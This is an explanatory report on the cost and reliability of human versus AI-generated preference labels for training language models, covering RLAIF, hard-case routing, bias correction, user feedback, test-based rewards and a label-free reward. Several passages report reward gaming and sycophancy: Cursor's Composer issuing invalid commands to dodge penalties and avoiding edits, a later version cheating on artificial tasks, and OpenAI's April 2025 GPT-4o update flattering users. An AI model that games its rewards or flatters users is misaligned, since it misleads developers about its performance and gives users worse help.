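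Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to figures from The Information collected by Epoch AI. Together with OpenAI's $9 billion, that is more than $13 billion, while the entire industry spends an estimated $10 billion or slightly more on data each year. The gap had probably widened by 2026, since OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training that year, according to a later report in The Decoder.

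Zhu and Kang's claim doesn't hold for the total development spending of the two companies with usable figures. It may still hold for a single final run or a short extra stage of training, where computing is cheap and experts write every example.

Forecasts of spending on data differ widely. OpenAI's 2025 plan had spending on experts and environments rising eightfold in five years, to $8 billion by 2030. Its planned training budget rises about sevenfold in two years, to $65 billion in 2027. DePue expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, because they are running out of free text and will have to buy private records or pay experts to create new material. Reaching that total would take more than twelve companies, each spending as much on data as OpenAI planned to.

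## Tests of cheaper substitutes for paid human judgement

A quick comparison costs about a dollar and an expert's task costs hundreds, so developers have good reason to look for cheaper judgements. These can come from other AI models, people who already use the developers' products, or programs that check answers.

### Asking a language model to judge

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether AI labels could replace human ones. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Their judge was PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. For Reddit summaries, it worked like this:

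1. The prompt described a good summary, gave the post and two summaries, and asked the model to explain which was better.
2. The software added the explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=".
3. The software read off the probabilities that the model would continue with "1" or "2" and scaled them to add up to 100%.
4. It repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results.

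Models tend to favour one position when comparing two summaries, so the model judges each pair in both orders and the label is the average. If it gives a summary an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is 70%. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

The largest model matched the human choice for 78% of summary pairs, compared with 63% for the smallest. Lee and colleagues note that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time on this kind of data. But the test included only pairs where the human evaluator had been very confident, which were probably easier to judge.

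They then trained policies on the same pairs of outputs, using either the original human labels or AI labels, and asked people to judge the results.

| What people judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers: win rate against the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: share rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

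The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In direct comparisons, the policies trained on AI labels won 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Some of the improvement in summaries came from length, and at equal length the estimated win rates against the starting model fall to 59% and 61%.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covers two runs of the model, each with 830 tokens (words or word pieces) of input and 61 of output. The human figure is Google Cloud's list price for reading 304 words. At those prices, labelling 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with AI and $61,600 with people.

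The estimate uses September 2023 prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. It also excludes the cost of setting up the AI judge and training human evaluators. AI labels replaced the human training data, but the researchers still needed people to evaluate the finished policies, which took about 18,000 ratings. They also used 3,000 to 4,000 existing human labels per task to choose the prompts.

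### Where models and people differ

More recent results depend heavily on the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four small language models to detect hate speech in TikTok comments. Three of the four did better with 25,000 AI labels than with the full set of human labels. The AI labels cost less than $100, while human labelling cost $100 to $400.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) asked three recent models whether sentences stated facts, expressed the writer's opinion or did both. The models matched the most common human answer 63% to 71% of the time, and did much better on factual sentences than on the others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges and people had substantially different preferences about long answers with citations. Superficial features, such as answer length or the year of a cited source, sometimes influenced the AI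 judges.

Consistent biases in an AI judge do more damage than scattered mistakes, which a reward model can average out. If the judge always favours longer answers, more labels only strengthen that preference in the reward model, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Developers can try using AI for most labels and people for the rest, but simply pooling the two kinds of label may not help. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to a full set of human labels, the win rate was 71%, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

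Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead looked for the AI labels most likely to be wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels.
2. For each pair, the software subtracts the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake.
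3. The software reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people judge the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then starts again from the second step.

After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole data set. The next table compares the resulting policies with the starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot data came from Anthropic and the summaries from OpenAI.

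| Training labels | Win rate, chatbot answers | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus 6% to 7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus 6% to 7% human labels on hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human judgements for 6% of the 161,000 chatbot comparisons would cost $9,660 instead of $161,000, at the illustrative price of $1 each. The researchers ran the process on a quarter of the data, so AI labels at $0.06 each would add about $2,400. If hard pairs took people twice as long as average ones, the total would rise from about $12,000 to about $22,000, which is about a seventh of the cost of using only human judgements.

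However, Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from existing data sets and corrected them, rather than having people judge new pairs. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. Policies trained on the corrected labels did better, but a developer who buys only 6% of the labels can't correct them this way, because the correction requires the other 94%.

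The corrected labels also make the test easier. The reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on chatbot answers with 6% human labels, but even a perfect reward model would score only 84% against single judgements from evaluators who are right 84% of the time. Therefore 6% is closer to a best case than to the share of human labels a developer should budget for.

### Correcting the bias instead

Another approach is to measure the AI judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge picks a new chatbot as the winner in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People also judge a random 500 of them. On those 500, the AI judge picks the new chatbot 68% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The AI judge overestimates the win rate by 8 points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 62%.

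*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training. The method calculates the training penalty from all the AI labels, then subtracts the average difference between the penalties from AI and trusted labels on the pairs that have both. It also adjusts for the two sets of answers, which may come from different models.

In a test on summaries, 20% of the labels were trusted and the rest came from an AI judge that favoured long summaries. Training on this mixture gave a win rate of 71.8% against reference summaries without a correction and 74.6% with one. Training on only trusted labels gave 81.6%. With the correction, 10% trusted labels did about as well as 30% without it (73.4% and 72.5%). Across three tasks, the correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels.

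No people took part in this study either. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, supplied the trusted labels for two tasks, and a reward model supplied them for the third. Xia and colleagues also deliberately biased the AI judges. The results show that the method can reduce a consistent bias, but human labels would be noisier and a real judge's biases would be less consistent.

There are several other ways to divide the work:

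- Miranda, Wang and colleagues, in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a program that sends each comparison to either a person or a language model.
- In *AURA* (2026), people check some of an AI judge's choices, and a model estimates how likely they would be to agree with each of the others.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* finds human-labelled comparisons that resemble a new one and shows them to the AI judges as examples.
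- *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on 500 labelled comparisons and uses it to label the rest. Matching the result with original labels alone took 1,000 to 2,500 of them, so the saving was twofold to fivefold.

### What it costs to check an AI judge

A developer who relies on an AI judge still needs human judgements to measure how often people agree with it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small check in which people compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of them ties. They agreed with the AI judge on 41 of the other 57 pairs, or 72%. The 95% confidence interval is 59% to 82%, so the judge could be mediocre or very good.

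The number of comparisons needed for a narrower margin of error is

n = 1.96² × 0.72 × 0.28 / margin²

For a margin of five points, n is 3.84 × 0.2016 / 0.0025, or 310. If 41% of comparisons end in ties, as they did in this study, the developer must buy about 522 comparisons. The table uses the previous section's illustrative prices of $1 for a quick comparison and $22.50 for an expert's comparison of long answers.

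| Margin of error | Comparisons without ties | Comparisons to buy | Quick comparisons | Expert comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 78 | 131 | $131 | $2,950 |
| 5 points | 310 | 522 | $522 | $11,700 |
| 3 points | 861 | 1,450 | $1,450 | $32,600 |

If each person judges many pairs, the developer needs more comparisons, for the reasons given in the section on sample sizes.

At $0.06 each, 100,000 AI labels cost $6,000, so one check at five points would add only 9%. But an AI judge may assess recipes well and legal advice poorly, and its accuracy may change as the policy improves. Checking five topics separately, four times during a project, would cost about $10,400 for quick comparisons, which is more than the AI labels cost. Even then, people would make about 10,400 judgements instead of 100,000.

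### Feedback from users

Companies with popular products get free judgements from their users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers shown side by side, or accept suggested code.

Cursor's code editor, described earlier, predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In about five minutes it handles as many requests as there were human comparisons for Llama 2. Each update cycle lasts 1.5 to 2 hours, in which 25 to 33 million requests arrive. Not every request leads to a suggestion, so there are fewer judgements than requests.

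Jackson and colleagues explain the training signal with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because its expected reward is 0.15, and show nothing when the chance is 10%, because the expected reward is then −0.15.

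The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) if users had the same number of opportunities for suggestions. The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. A model could also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only short, obvious edits. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore also reports how many of the suggested characters users accepted and kept.

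### Why free judgements aren't equivalent to paid ones

Paid evaluators judge whatever the developer gives them, while users choose when to respond. This creates selection bias, meaning that the judgements collected differ systematically from those everyone would have given. For example, a frank answer might help more people than a flattering one, but people who like the flattering answer might be more likely to click.

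| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People it helps | 800 | 600 |
| Thumbs up | 16 (2% of those it helps) | 60 (10% of those it helps) |
| Thumbs down | 10 (5% of the others) | 20 (5% of the others) |
| Positive share of ratings | 62% | 75% |

The flattering answer gets better ratings although it helps fewer people. As with any skewed sample, collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this.

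Users also judge answers for a different purpose than paid evaluators, who can follow written instructions and look up facts. A user who asks about a medical symptom usually can't tell whether a reassuring answer is correct. Most users see only one answer, and their click records how they felt about it at the time.

The model can also influence which of its actions receive feedback. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, issues commands to read files and run programs. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer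 edits and changed the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

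The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's account was an early assessment and doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

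More user feedback, from a trial with a small share of users, didn't reveal the problem before release. Those users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would give expert testing more weight. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

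In this case, a few paid experts noticed something that a much larger number of free judgements had not revealed. User ratings are still useful for finding failures, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They are less suitable as a reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever gets clicks.

### Tests and proofs

For some tasks, a program can judge the result. It can run code on test cases, compare a number with a known answer, or check that every step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. Each check costs very little, and fatigue and flattery don't affect the outcome.

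People still have to define the task and decide what counts as success. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem captures the question someone wanted to answer. Tests of a sorting program might check that the numbers come out in order without checking that none are missing.

Tests that pass wrong solutions matter most when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a model solves 10% of its tasks, and the tests mistakenly pass 5% of its wrong solutions. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 correct solutions and 45 wrong ones will pass. Nearly a third of the rewarded solutions are therefore wrong, and training will make similar wrong solutions more common.

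Like the rubrics in the previous section, a good check is expensive to write but can grade any number of answers.

Developers can also reuse checks that people wrote for other purposes. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started with software that already had many tests. An AI agent removed a feature while keeping the rest working, and the model was then rewarded for rebuilding the feature so that it passed its tests. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version, but found that creating them at this scale could lead the model to cheat in unexpected ways.

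Tests work less well for a condolence letter or a holiday plan, which have no single correct result. A developer can give an AI judge a list of criteria, but then needs to check its judgements against people's.

### A reward without labels

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, propose a reward for open-ended answers that needs neither tests nor new judgements. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a second language model, called the verifier, calculates how likely it would have been to write each word. The less surprising the answer, the higher the reward:

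surprise = average of −ln(the verifier's probability for each word)

If the verifier gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the average surprise is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.92)/3, or 0.61. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, it is 2.00. The actual method uses pieces of words and compares the answers position by position. A capable verifier should give good answers a lower average surprise than bad ones.

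The researchers trained small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a somewhat larger verifier. Two language models then judged answers to 805 prompts. The trained models beat their starting versions 52.5% to 71.4% of the time.

In a control experiment on one small model, a verifier with random settings, which had learned nothing about language, still produced a win rate of 55.8%. The best verifier reached 70.0%, so nearly 30% of the improvement over 50% appeared without any meaningful judgement of quality.

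In a direct comparison on 805 prompts, judges preferred a model trained on preference labels to one trained with Gorbett and Shirazi's method, which won 44.0% of the time. That is below 50% by more than the margin of error, which is at most about 3.5 points. Gorbett and Shirazi say their method matches training on labels, and the two models did get similar results when each was compared with a third model, at 36.2% and 37.6%.

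An answer that the verifier finds unsurprising can also be wrong, especially if the verifier shares a common misconception. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might only teach the policy to imitate the verifier's style. They did not run human evaluations or test large models. The verifier had already been trained to follow instructions, so "label-free" means only that the method needs no new labels.

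### The cases for replacing people and for keeping them

The best evidence for replacing paid evaluators with AI is that people liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels. Human evaluators are also an imperfect standard, often agreeing with each other only about 73% of the time. If they are right 84% of the time and an AI judge's mistakes are independent of theirs, the judge needs to be right only about 82% of the time to agree with them in 72% of cases. An AI judge that is nearly as accurate as a person and costs a tenth as much is a good bargain, and it can label each new batch immediately during online training.

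An AI judge's mistakes may not be independent. A single model that labels 100,000 pairs applies the same bias to all of them, while a varied group of people will at least disagree with one another. Asking the same model again won't reveal the bias. Even the studies that support AI labels depend on human judgements, or on other models used as substitutes for them. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law, where a hidden bias could do serious harm.

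This is a strong argument for paying people to set the standard and check the substitutes, but a weaker one for paying them to label every training example. A check needs hundreds or thousands of judgements, while developers have often bought tens of thousands or more for training. Developers may need many more human judgements before they can trust a substitute if the task is new or the quality of an answer is a matter of taste.
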